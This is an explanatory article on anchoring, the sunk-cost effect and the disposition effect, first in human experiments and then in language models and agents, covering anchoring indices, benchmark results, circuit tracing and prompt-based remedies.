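# Anchoring, sunk costs and the disposition effect in language model agents

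## Anchoring, sunk costs and the disposition effect defined

Anchoring, the sunk-cost effect and the disposition effect are decision-making patterns in which something from the past changes a choice that should rest on present facts. In anchoring, a number seen early shifts a later estimate towards it. In the sunk-cost effect, people continue with a plan because they have already put money, time or effort into it. In the disposition effect, investors sell assets that have risen since purchase and keep those that have fallen. Psychologists and economists described all three in people between 1974 and 1985. Researchers now look for them in language models, especially in language model agents, which make long series of decisions with their own earlier numbers, attempts and failures in their context.

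Suppose a company asks a language model agent to speed up a nightly data job that takes 50 minutes. The request includes an engineer's guess that the database causes about 80% of the delay. The agent starts rewriting the database queries and has finished half of them after sixty steps, when it first measures the job properly. It finds that the database accounts for 4 of the 50 minutes, or 8%, and that the job spends most of the rest waiting for a file from another server. Finishing the rewrite can therefore save four minutes at most. But the guess and the sixty steps of work are still in the text that the agent reads before its next choice. If the agent now estimates the database's share at 30%, it is anchoring on the engineer's guess. It shows the sunk-cost effect if it finishes the rewrite because of the sixty steps it has already taken.

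### Agents, contexts and training

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a command or buying a share, sees the result, and chooses again. Its context is all the text it can see when it produces an output, including its own earlier outputs. Each turn of the loop adds an action and a result, so at step sixty-one the model reads sixty of each along with the original request. The full sequence of actions and results in one run is called the trajectory.

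People forget their bad guesses, or at least the exact wording, but an agent's bad guess stays in its context word for word unless the surrounding software cuts or summarises it. The model processes that text again every time it produces an output. In practice, asking whether the past biases an agent therefore means asking how old text changes its next action.

In pretraining, the underlying model learns to predict a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, human preferences or task rewards, such as a reward for code that passes its tests. Either stage might produce anchoring, sunk-cost effects or the disposition effect. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) propose in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* that a model can pick up human decision-making habits from human writing. A reward for finishing tasks could also plausibly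 teach persistence.

### Anchoring

The classic demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Then they asked for the percentage itself. People whose number was 10 gave a median estimate of 25, and people whose number was 65 gave a median estimate of 45. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

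The number on the wheel is the anchor, a value or piece of evidence encountered early that pulls a later judgement towards itself. The wheel has no connection with the membership of the United Nations, so the subjects' estimates should not have depended on the number that came up.

People can also generate an anchor themselves. In the same article, Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. This version is closer to agent work, where the agent often produces the early figure itself.

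Researchers measure the strength of the pull with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate after the high anchor − estimate after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group sees the anchor 100 and estimates 180, while another sees 500 and estimates 340. The estimates are 160 apart and the anchors 400 apart, so the index is 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means estimates move one for one with it. The wheel experiment gives an index of 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

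### Sunk costs and escalation of commitment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. The sunk-cost effect is a greater tendency to continue because of that past spending, with future costs and benefits held equal. It violates a principle from economics, which *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) states as "Only incremental costs should influence decisions, not sunk costs."

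In practice, this means comparing future costs with future returns. If a project needs another $1m and will then return $0.6m, finishing it loses the company $0.4m, so the company should drop it whether it has already spent nothing or $9m. In the second case, continuing would increase the total loss from $9m to $9.4m. If the project would instead return $3m, the company should finish it, even if it has already spent $9m and cannot break even overall.

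Arkes and Blumer's cleanest test was a vignette, a short written scenario ending in a decision. They asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. The trips fell on the same weekend, and neither ticket could be returned. Everyone should have picked Wisconsin, since the money was spent either way, but 33 of the 61 students picked Michigan.

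Arkes and Blumer also tested the sunk cost effect with real money. The Ohio University theatre's ticket office sold season tickets to 60 people, randomly charging them the full price of $15 or giving them a discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer excluded six buyers who had come as couples. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used an average of 4.11 tickets each, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test and had disappeared by the second half of the season.

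Arkes and Blumer's most dramatic result is harder to interpret. In one vignette, an airline company has put $10m into a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a better plane, and 41 of 48 people would still spend the last 10% of the funds. When the company had spent nothing and was deciding whether to put its last $1m into such a plane, only 10 of 60 said yes. But $1m completes a large project in the first story and pays for a whole, presumably cheap, plane in the second. Arkes and Blumer saw the problem and ran the second story again with $10m, and again 10 of 60 said yes. That made the planes comparable, but it also made the future outlay ten times larger than in the first story. No pair of versions holds both the remaining cost and the product fixed, so some of the gap may reflect sensible choices. Arkes and Blumer concede that their more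 complex stories are less pure than the ones about the ski trip and the theatre.

All these cases involve money, whereas an agent has mostly spent steps. Researchers disagree about whether past mental effort has the same effect on people. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) note in *Cognition* that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an early finding that it does.

Escalation of commitment is the broader term for putting more resources into a failing course of action, whether because of sunk costs or for another reason. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, studied one other possible reason, responsibility for the original decision. In his experiment, 240 undergraduates played a financial officer at a company in decline. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10m for research and development, and the rest learned that another officer had already chosen. All then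 saw five years of results, in which the funded division had either recovered or declined further while the other did the opposite, and divided another $20m between the two. According to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), participants who had made the first choice themselves gave their original division 64.8% of the new money after bad results and 46.0% after good results.

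Armstrong and colleagues raise a serious objection to reading this as throwing good money after bad. Staw's subjects did not have the facts to work out which division would earn more on the next dollar, and a reasonable person could have defended either choice. Good or bad results are information about the future, so a difference between subjects who saw good results and those who saw bad ones does not show that anyone made a mistake. The objection does not extend to the effect of responsibility, because, given the same figures, who approved the first $10m should make no difference to the return on the $20m.

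Later replications have mostly not supported the original finding. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) gave a Polish translation to 365 people and found no effect of responsibility; participants put more into whichever division was doing better. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) tested 400 people online and did find an effect. After bad results, people who had made the first choice gave the chosen division $8.41m on average, against $6.99m from people who had inherited the choice. After good results the figures were $11.49m and $9.02m. So responsibility made people stick with a choice, but bad results made them invest less, the opposite of what Staw saw. These studies therefore don't provide a single human baseline for language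 models tested on Staw's scenario.

Over-persistence, a related term, means continuing after the agent's own evidence shows that further effort cannot succeed. It need not be related to past investment, and most examples come from coding agents.

### The disposition effect

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell assets that have gained value since purchase more readily than assets that have lost value. Suppose an investor bought one share at $30 and another at $80, and both are now worth $50 and have the same prospects. If the investor needs cash, they have no reason to prefer selling the share bought at $30, because the purchase price doesn't affect future returns. Taxes can make the purchase price matter, but they usually favour selling the share that has lost value, since a realised loss can reduce the tax bill.

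Shefrin and Statman (1985) first formally analysed the disposition effect in *The Disposition to Sell Winners Too Early and Ride Losers Too Long*. According to Kaustia (2018), in *Disposition Effect*, they started from records of 2,500 customers of an American brokerage between 1964 and 1970. About 60% of those customers' completed trades had made a profit, which the researchers who first analysed the records attributed to skill. Shefrin and Statman suspected that the customers were selling their winning shares and keeping their losing shares, which didn't count as completed trades. They pointed out that the split between gains and losses stayed at about 60 to 40 however long the customers had held the shares, whereas investors trying to reduce their tax should have taken losses early and waited at least six months to take gains, when a lower rate applied. They also found that people withdrew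 more money from mutual funds in months when the market did well than in months when it did badly.

This did not settle the matter, because the records did not show what the customers had chosen to keep. In a published discussion of the article, the economist George Constantinides judged that the evidence was not enough to decide between the rational and behavioural accounts. Terrance Odean later compared sales with the gains and losses still available to sell in 10,000 brokerage accounts, and found that investors realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses. Kaustia also cites a laboratory experiment by Martin Weber and Colin Camerer, with six invented shares and fourteen rounds of trading, in which subjects were about 50% more likely to realise a gain than a loss.

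The disposition effect and the sunk-cost effect may have a common source in people. Abandoning a project and selling a share at a loss both turn a possible loss into a certain one. According to prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice under risk, people find certain losses especially hard to accept. Arkes and Blumer also attribute the sunk-cost effect to the wish not to look wasteful, and Shefrin and Statman also attribute the disposition effect to regret. A language model may not have anything corresponding to these motives, so the same behaviour in a model could have different causes.

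### When the past should count

An anchor can carry information. The engineer's guess of 80% was useful evidence before the agent had measured anything. If an estimator has its own figure and then hears a second, independent one that is equally reliable, the best combined estimate is halfway between them. Choosing that midpoint gives an anchoring index of 0.5, though the estimator has made no error. The proper index is higher when the source is better, and it is zero only when the anchor is arbitrary, like a number from a wheel of fortune. Timothy Wilson and colleagues therefore treat the influence of arbitrary values as a separate kind of anchoring effect.

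The essayist Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that many supposed sunk-cost errors are not errors. The mistake is plain in a toy model where a person picks a $6 option over a $10 option because they picked it before. Real choices are rarely like that, since earlier work often lowers the remaining cost and switching to something new has its own costs. Gwern also suggests that persistence helps people learn, because someone who drops every project for a more promising one never finds out what any of them was worth.

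The most interesting of these arguments, which Gwern takes from a paper by Preston McAfee and colleagues, is that the money a project has already used up without succeeding is evidence of how much more it will need. That evidence can favor continuing or stopping, depending on the project. If an agent knows a bug is in one of ten files and has searched nine without finding it, it should certainly open the tenth. But if it has tried nine variations of one repair without success, that sort of repair probably does not work. McAfee and colleagues note that past investment is irrelevant only when the chance of success at each further step stays constant.

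Concern for reputation can also lead people to continue a failing project. A manager who abandons one may lose a promotion, so continuing can be good for the manager even when it is bad for the firm. Gwern interprets the Concorde airliner this way. The British and French governments kept paying for an aircraft they did not expect to make money, and at every stage the politicians and officials had their own reasons to continue.

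Gwern is persuasive about large organisations and about projects where people are still learning. The ski trip is harder to explain this way. Nobody learns anything or saves any future cost by going to Michigan, and no one is watching, yet more than half of the students chose the trip they expected to enjoy less. Where Gwern's reasons do apply, they are consistent with the forward-looking rule, because remaining cost, chance of success and damage to a reputation all lie in the future. An experiment therefore has to hold these factors fixed before it can attribute a choice to sunk costs.

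### Changing only what should not matter

Gwern describes a mouse study that shows how to do this. Dario Maestripieri and Enrico Alleva tested whether mothers defend a litter according to the care they have already given it. Some mothers had raised four pups from birth. Others had raised eight for about a week, until the experimenters removed four a few hours before putting a strange male in the cage. Both groups then had four pups to protect, but the second group had put in much more care. The two groups defended their litters equally hard, and mothers who still had eight pups fought harder than either.

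The same test works for models. Researchers change only the feature that should be irrelevant and see whether the decision changes. That feature is an arbitrary number for anchoring, the purchase price for the disposition effect, and the amount already spent for sunk costs, with the remaining cost and expected return stated and unchanged. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) applies the test to escalation. The model reads about a past decision and evidence that the decision was poor, then rates its intention to change it. One version attributes the decision to the model and the other to somebody else. A model shows the bias if it reports a weaker intention to change the decision when the decision is described as its own.

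It is easy to change too much between the conditions of an experiment. Barkett and colleagues adapted Staw's experiment for an OpenAI model, o4-mini, and varied responsibility and results as he had. But they also told the model that had made the first investment that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement. They didn't tell this to the model that had inherited the investment, so a difference between the two could come from responsibility or from the threat. A difference could also arise by chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A single pair of runs is therefore very weak evidence, and Barkett and colleagues ran each combination 500 times.

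For the agent with the slow data job, the test would start just after the measurement. To test for anchoring, the experimenter would keep the engineer's guess at 80% in one set of runs and change it to 10% in another. The agent has just measured the true share, so its estimate should be 8% in both. To test for sunk costs, the experimenter would leave the half-rewritten queries unchanged, but in some runs the agent would have written them and in others it would have found them there when it started. The remaining work and the four minutes it could save would be the same in both cases.

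## How a number in the prompt moves a model's estimate

In the simplest tests of anchoring, a model makes a single estimate from a prompt that contains a high number in some runs and a low number in others. The context contains none of the model's earlier work.

### Early results on GPT models

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 62 questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The questions came from a game in which people predict everyday events, such as Tesla's share price next Tuesday or the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. Every prompt included a background fact, such as the temperature the previous Sunday (68°F). One version of the prompt added a low number, and another added a high one. For most questions, these numbers were also facts, such as the share's lowest and highest prices the previous Tuesday. For twelve questions, they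 were forecasts by people connected with the game, such as Tom's forecast of 60°F and Sally's of 76°F. Lou and Sun treat these forecasts as expert opinions. Each model answered each version 30 times.

The answers nearly always moved towards the added number. Leaving aside eight questions whose background fact was irrelevant, Lou and Sun counted 11 exceptions in 162 comparisons, nine from GPT-3.5. The expert forecasts moved the answers most. On two of the twelve questions, the average answers of GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved by exactly the gap between the forecasts, which is an anchoring index of 1. GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions in an earlier study.

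Lou and Sun conclude that anchors shift stronger models' answers in the expected direction more consistently, though not necessarily further. On one question with anchors 28 apart, the average answers under the two anchors differed by 22.5 for GPT-3.5, 7.3 for GPT-4 and 3.8 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 was less consistent because its answers varied more from run to run, so they sometimes moved away from the anchor by chance.

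Most of these anchors also carry information. Last Tuesday's highest price is some evidence about next Tuesday's price, and a forecaster may know something that the prompt leaves out. The correct index for such questions is therefore above zero, but nobody knows by how much, so an index of 0.45 could be too high, too low or about right.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used numbers that carry less information. For 60 questions, they first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than some value, such as whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then asked for the answer. For 40 others, they only mentioned an unrelated number, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. They put each version to eleven models, usually 100 times, and counted a question as anchored if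 the shift in answers was both statistically significant and large.

GPT-4o was anchored on 36.7% of the higher-or-lower questions but only 12.8% of the slot-machine questions. For Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, the figures were 47.7% and 67.5%. Huang and colleagues used different thresholds for the two kinds of question, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Still, the larger model seems to have learned to disregard a number that has nothing to do with the question. The number in a higher-or-lower question is harder to disregard, perhaps for a good reason. Someone who asks whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords implies that 2,500 is a plausible figure, while a number from a slot machine carries no such implication.

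### Known facts and invented quantities

Models have also read about anchoring experiments in pretraining, so their behaviour in such experiments is hard to interpret: a model may produce the textbook result because it recognises the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) introduces a benchmark, PsyAgentBench, to deal with this problem. It runs each classic psychology experiment in several versions. Some name the experiment in the prompt, while others present the same task as routine work. Some use the textbook material, while others keep the structure but use invented content. Bose also varied the model's persona, using one sentence to describe it as either warm and cooperative or sceptical and independent-minded, or giving no description.

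Naming the experiment in the prompt can greatly change a model's answers. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, people hear everyone else give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third then give it too. Bose ran a text version on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. The model followed the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named Asch's study, but never when the prompt described an ordinary task. The sunk-cost effect, by contrast, did not appear in any version.

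Anchoring depended on something else. Bose ran this test on gpt-oss-120B alone, with 150 to 160 answers for each combination of conditions, and calculated the median anchoring index:

| Type of question | Prompt | Sceptical persona | No persona | Warm persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | Routine task | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Known facts | Names the experiment | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
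| Invented quantities | Routine task | 0.901 | 0.951 | 0.955 |
| Invented quantities | Names the experiment | 0.980 | 1.010 | 1.005 |

Bose compares the model with a human figure of about 0.49. On general-knowledge questions, the model gave the answer it already had, and the anchor made no difference. On questions about invented commodities, it gave roughly the anchor as its answer. In 3% to 4% of the answers about invented quantities, the model rejected a very small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Bose reports medians so that these answers do not dominate the results.

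The commodity does not exist, so nobody can know its price, and the anchor was the only information in the prompt. Using the anchor as the estimate is therefore arguably the best the model could do, even though an index of 0.95 looks like extreme bias. Bose's earlier drafts called the pattern mechanical, but Bose now gives both interpretations equal weight.

A little arithmetic shows why the experiment cannot decide between them. Suppose a model has its own estimate, with error variance *s*², and sees a number from an unbiased, independent source with error variance *a*². The most accurate combination gives the number a weight of

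*w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *a*²)

and gives its own estimate the rest. If the number changes and the model's own estimate does not, the combined estimate moves by *w* times the change. So *w* is also the anchoring index that a perfect reasoner would show. When the model knows the answer exactly, *s* is zero and so is the index. When it knows nothing, *s* is enormous and the index is close to 1. A perfect reasoner who trusted the source would therefore produce both halves of Bose's table. So would a model that has no sense of reliability at all and just copies a nearby number whenever it cannot recall an answer.

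A perfect reasoner and a model that copies would differ on questions where the model has partial knowledge. If the model's own estimate is typically half as far from the truth as the source's number, a perfect reasoner gives that number a weight of 0.2. If the number comes from a random generator, the weight should be zero however little the model knows. A copying model's estimate would still move with the random number, and would move more the less the model knew. Bose's design could include such questions, but Bose had not yet run them.

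Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a similar test on much newer models. Jhang wrote or selected 50 factual questions for the main experiment and set the anchors at 1.5 times the true answer and at the true answer divided by 1.5. Some prompts said the number came from an unrelated random-number generator, and others attributed the same number to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated the index using logarithms, so it measures proportional changes. Since the high anchor is 2.25 times the low one, an index of 1 means the estimates also differ by a factor of 2.25.

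With random numbers, Qwen3-8B, a small model that Jhang ran without its reasoning mode, had an index of about 0.95. Its estimates were roughly 2.15 times as high after the high number as after the low one. The prompt had said that the number was random, so this is hard to defend as a sensible use of information. The index for gpt-oss-120b was 0.039, a difference of about 3%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 also had small average indices.

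A small index may only mean that a model knew the answers. A pilot run found this problem with GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Jhang dropped the planned significance tests of anchoring for them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b passed the same check, so they presumably had real gaps in their knowledge, and neither showed statistically significant anchoring on random numbers. For gpt-oss-120b, this favours the charitable interpretation of Bose's result, which is that the model returns a number almost unchanged when it has nothing else to use, but nearly ignores one when the prompt says the number is random and the question has a real answer. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a non-significant result can hide a modest effect. A clean test would also sort the questions by how well the model knew each one.

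Many figures that an agent needs are more like Bose's invented commodities than general knowledge. For example, no model learned in pretraining how much of one company's nightly data job the database accounts for, so an index close to 1 is not a concern until the agent has measured the job.

### Confidence and the probabilities behind an answer

An anchor can affect a model without changing its answer. A model generates text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every possible next piece before the software picks one. A number in the prompt may raise the probability of high answers while the most likely answer stays the same. Lou and Sun's data suggest this could easily happen, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o often gave the same number in all 30 runs.

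*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured the probabilities of the models' answers directly. The questions were modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, but most asked about other groups of countries in the United Nations, such as Asian or French-speaking ones, to avoid the famous example. Valencia-Clavijo calculated the probability that each model would give each whole-number answer from 0% to 100%, scaled the 101 probabilities to add up to one, and used them as weights to average the answers. The anchoring effect is the difference between the averages after the numbers 65 and 10.

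The six models were small and are now old, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. Their average estimates mostly rose with the anchor, but by very different amounts. The median rise across models was 7.17 percentage points, an index of about 0.13, compared with 0.36 in the original human experiment. Valencia-Clavijo warns against giving this comparison much weight, because the human figure comes from a single question. The rises mostly persisted with other pairs of numbers 55 apart, such as 20 and 75.

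Valencia-Clavijo also tried to measure how much the anchor itself contributed. The prompt had four parts: a sentence setting the scene, a higher-or-lower question, a request for an estimate, and the number. These parts have only 16 possible combinations, so Valencia-Clavijo could run them all and calculate how much adding the number changed the log-probability of each answer on average. The results often disagreed with the first measure. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor usually raised the expected answer, but the number's average contribution was lower with the high anchor than with the low one.

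This can happen because the second measure averages over all 101 answers, so it mainly captures whether the number makes percentages in general more likely. An anchor could shift probability from the answer 20% to the answer 60% without changing that average. Valencia-Clavijo notes that the method measures the influence of parts of the prompt and does not reveal what happens inside the model.

A model's confidence helps to explain why anchors affect some estimates more than others. In *Anchoring depends on confidence and post-training in language models* (2026), Hillary Owusu and Naomi Feldman found that confident models can resist an anchor even when they are wrong, while models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their answers are accurate. This account of their findings comes from a later paper, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman,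 2026).

This complicates the idea that knowledge protects a model from anchors. The proper weight in the formula above depends on how wrong the model's answer is likely to be, but the model can only use its own estimate of that error. An overconfident model will ignore a number it should have used, and its anchoring index will be near zero. An index near zero is therefore a good result only when the anchor is uninformative or the model's answer is already right.

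### Tracing the effect inside a model

Owusu and colleagues then looked for the parts of a model that carry the anchor's influence. They studied the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have only been pretrained, and the versions trained further to follow instructions.

They needed a task with a single measurable output, so they turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options. The options always included the true answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. For one question these were 27, 15 and 49 days. The anchored prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine showing one of the anchors. A control prompt replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length.

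Owusu and colleagues then defined the quantity that they wanted to trace:

*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

The scores are logits, the raw values that a model calculates before turning them into probabilities. If *m* falls when the number appears, the anchor option's score has risen relative to the correct option's. On average, *m* fell in all four models, with both low and high anchors. The models' average answers also moved towards the anchor, by as much as 20% of the range of options in the instruction-tuned Qwen model and by only about 4% in base Llama.

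A language model is a stack of layers, each containing components that pass signals to later components. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons process the information at each position. Owusu and colleagues treated the model as a network, with these components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. For every edge, they measured how much the signal changed between the control prompt and the anchored prompt. They then scored the edge by multiplying that change by the gradient of *m*, which is how strongly *m* responds to a small change in the signal. An edge scores high if the anchor changes its signal and that change affects the answer. The most reliable version of the method averaged the gradient over a series of steps between the two prompts.

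These scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening in the model. They kept the highest-scoring edges at their values from the control run and replaced everything else with values from the anchored run. Then they measured how much of the lost ground came back:

share recovered = (*m* with the kept edges − *m* anchored) ÷ (*m* control − *m* anchored)

Keeping connections (edges) worked much better than keeping whole components. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the best edge method recovered between 92% and 97% of the gap, while the two component methods recovered between 36% and 71%. There does not seem to be an anchoring component that someone could switch off. Small sets of connections were less dependable. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections recovered 92% of the gap in base Qwen but only 41% in the instruction-tuned Llama model.

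The important edges were in the middle and later layers in Qwen and in earlier layers in Llama. Huang and colleagues had traced anchoring to early layers, so their finding may not hold for every model family. Within each model, the circuits for low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their edges, and a circuit found with one kind of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

Owusu and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared anchoring pathway, but the model may simply favour an option it has already seen in the prompt. The anchor appears both in the slot-machine sentence and among the answer options, so such copying would also lower *m*. It would use the same connections for high and low numbers, and it need not involve any sense of quantity. An experiment could separate the two explanations by leaving the anchor out of the options and checking whether the model's answers still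 moved towards values near the anchor.

Post-training changed the circuit more than the direction of the anchor did. The base and instruction-tuned versions shared about two thirds of their top edges, but a small circuit found in one version did not always work in the other. When the researchers used the instruction-tuned Qwen model's ranking to choose 5% of the edges in the base model, recovery with low anchors dropped from 92% to 29%. A repair designed for one version might therefore fail after further training.

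The experiment does not provide such a repair, because the intervention needs a matching prompt without the anchor, and anyone who has that prompt can use it instead. The experiment also traced the circuits in only one multiple-choice format, with one way of scoring it. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, the correlation between changes in *m* and shifts in the average answer was only 0.18 for high anchors, so the traced signal explains rather little of that model's behaviour. Because the slot-machine numbers are always irrelevant, the results don't show whether a useful number would affect the answer through the same connections. If it did, blocking them would also make the model worse at using evidence.

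### How much depends on the experiment

Researchers can reasonably run an anchoring experiment in many ways, and the choice can decide the result. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated this in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* by varying six such choices. She tested nine models from OpenAI, Google's Gemini family and Meta's Llama family, with an opening instruction that gave the model a human-like persona, one that offered an incentive, or none. She used three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of introducing the number, and five questions, and calculated each result with and without outliers. This produced 9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications, each with its own anchoring index.

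The indices ranged from below zero, where answers moved away from the anchor, to above 1. The usual human range is 0.3 to 0.6. A researcher could choose among defensible specifications to report that models anchor like people, do not anchor, or move away from the anchor. A researcher could even report the same human-like result in three models from different companies, which would make the result look robust. Vaccaro presents this as an illustration and takes no position on whether anchoring in models is real.

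The range is weak evidence of a problem because a few noisy results out of 2,430 are enough to widen it, and it does not show how common each value was. Some of the variation may also be legitimate. If some models know the answers to some of the five questions, even a perfect reasoner's index would vary, although it would stay between 0 and 1. Indices below 0 or above 1 must come from chance or from a real peculiarity of the model or prompt.

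The pricing study *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* found that the effect of an anchor differed between models. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of 13.12% and GPT-4.5 had one of 5.67%. The other models gave exactly the same answer in every run, whatever the anchor. Testing only one model could therefore have suggested either that anchoring distorts prices or that it does not exist.

An index from a single study describes one model with one set of prompts, questions and scoring rules. Lou and Sun's 0.45 for GPT-4 and Bose's 0.95 for gpt-oss-120B do not show that gpt-oss-120B is more biased, because almost everything else about the two studies also differed. Comparisons within an experiment are more trustworthy. Bose's gap between known and invented quantities comes from one model and one set of questions, but it appeared with every persona, whether or not the prompt named the experiment, and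 few scoring rules could produce a difference as large as that between 0 and 0.9.

Vaccaro proposes preregistration as a remedy, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, prompts, models and analysis before collecting data. The economist John Horton and colleagues have objected that this makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the problem, since a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report the one that worked. She is right about the incentive, but preregistering a study of one specification would not show whether its result holds under others. Her better suggestion is to preregister a set of models and prompts and report all the results. Jhang did something like this, publishing the hypotheses and the smallest effects of interest before the main experiment, and then reported that most of the tests had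 found nothing.

### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce anchoring change the prompt. Lou and Sun tried four such changes on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using the twelve questions with expert forecasts. They asked the models to reason step by step, to state general principles before answering, to review and correct their reasoning, or to ignore the expert's forecast. None of these reliably reduced the effect. Even when asked to ignore the forecast, each model gave average answers that differed by exactly 8 on one question where the two forecasts were 8 apart. This failure is more telling than the original effect, because it may be reasonable to follow an expert's forecast, but not after the user has said to ignore it.

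Showing the models both forecasts at once seemed to work better. On eight of the twelve questions, GPT-4's answer returned to about what it had been without a forecast. But in those cases the forecasts lay on either side of the original answer, so averaging them would have had the same effect. The method failed when the original answer did not lie between the forecasts. On one question, GPT-4 answered 234,700 without a forecast and about 453,500 with both.

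Telling a model that it is in an anchoring study does not help either. In Bose's experiment, this raised the index for invented quantities slightly, from 0.951 to 1.010 with no persona.

Models trained to reason at length before answering seem somewhat less prone to anchoring. In Huang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, in their reasoning modes, were anchored on 22% and 25% of the questions, the lowest rates among the eleven models. GPT-4o was close behind at 27.3%. These models also differ in size and training data, so the small gap is weak evidence that reasoning reduces anchoring. Jhang cites a study of simulated price negotiations by Yoshiki Takenami and colleagues that also found less anchoring in reasoning models.

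Some research on people has found that the average of several guesses by one person can be more accurate than a single guess. Jhang tested this remedy on models by prompting them for five estimates and a weight for each, then taking the weighted average. For Qwen3-8B, which had been copying the number in the prompt, this cut the index on random numbers from 0.946 to 0.338. For gpt-oss-120b, which had mostly ignored the number, it raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197, so that estimates after the high number were about 17% higher than after the low one, up from 3%. A person's guesses at different times are at least partly independent, but a model writes all five in one answer, with the anchor and the earlier guesses in its context.

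Asking for answers on an unusual scale has a similar drawback. In a pilot on GPT-4o mini with only four problems per condition, Jhang asked for five estimates on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100. The gap between high-anchor and low-anchor answers fell from 3.27 to 0.87 percentage points. A larger preregistered experiment then tested smaller scales on probability problems without added anchors. The models repeated numbers from the prompt far less often, but their answers were further from the truth.

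## How first evidence and first answers shape later steps

An agent usually makes several judgements in sequence. It reads a document, forms a view, decides what to look up next and judges again, with the first document and its first view still in its context. Several biases can arise in this process, and they are easy to confuse because they all favour whatever came first.

A numerical anchor is a number that pulls an estimate towards it. An order effect occurs when presenting the same evidence in a different order changes the conclusion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a hypothesis one already holds, or to give such evidence too much weight. A model can also give more weight to an answer because the answer is its own, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

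All four could affect the agent with the slow data job. The engineer's figure of 80% could act as an anchor. If the agent blamed the database only because it read the database's log first, that would be an order effect. Confirmation bias could make it keep searching the database's logs and leave the file server's unread. And if it had written at step three that the database was the cause, attachment would make it slower to drop that claim than if a colleague had made it.

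### Why the order of evidence should not matter

Suppose the agent thinks the database and the file server are equally likely to be the cause, so the odds on the database are 1 to 1. It finds a warning about slow queries, which is four times as likely to appear if the database is the cause. It also finds that the database's processor sat idle most of the night, which is six times as likely if the file server is the cause. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the agent multiplies the odds by each ratio. (This assumes that, whichever cause is the real one, neither finding makes the other more likely.)

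Warning first: 1 × 4 = 4, then 4 × 1/6 = 2/3

Idle processor first: 1 × 1/6 = 1/6, then 1/6 × 4 = 2/3

Odds of 2/3 are a probability of 40%, so the agent should end up in the same place either way.

An agent's belief before it has seen all the evidence depends on the order of the findings. The probability that the database is to blame is 80% after the warning alone and about 14% after the idle processor alone. An agent that stops after one finding, perhaps because its budget has run out, will blame the database in one case and the file server in the other, even if it updates correctly. The order can also carry information, since a good search engine puts better sources first. Experimenters studying order effects therefore have to make the order uninformative and record which evidence the agent saw.

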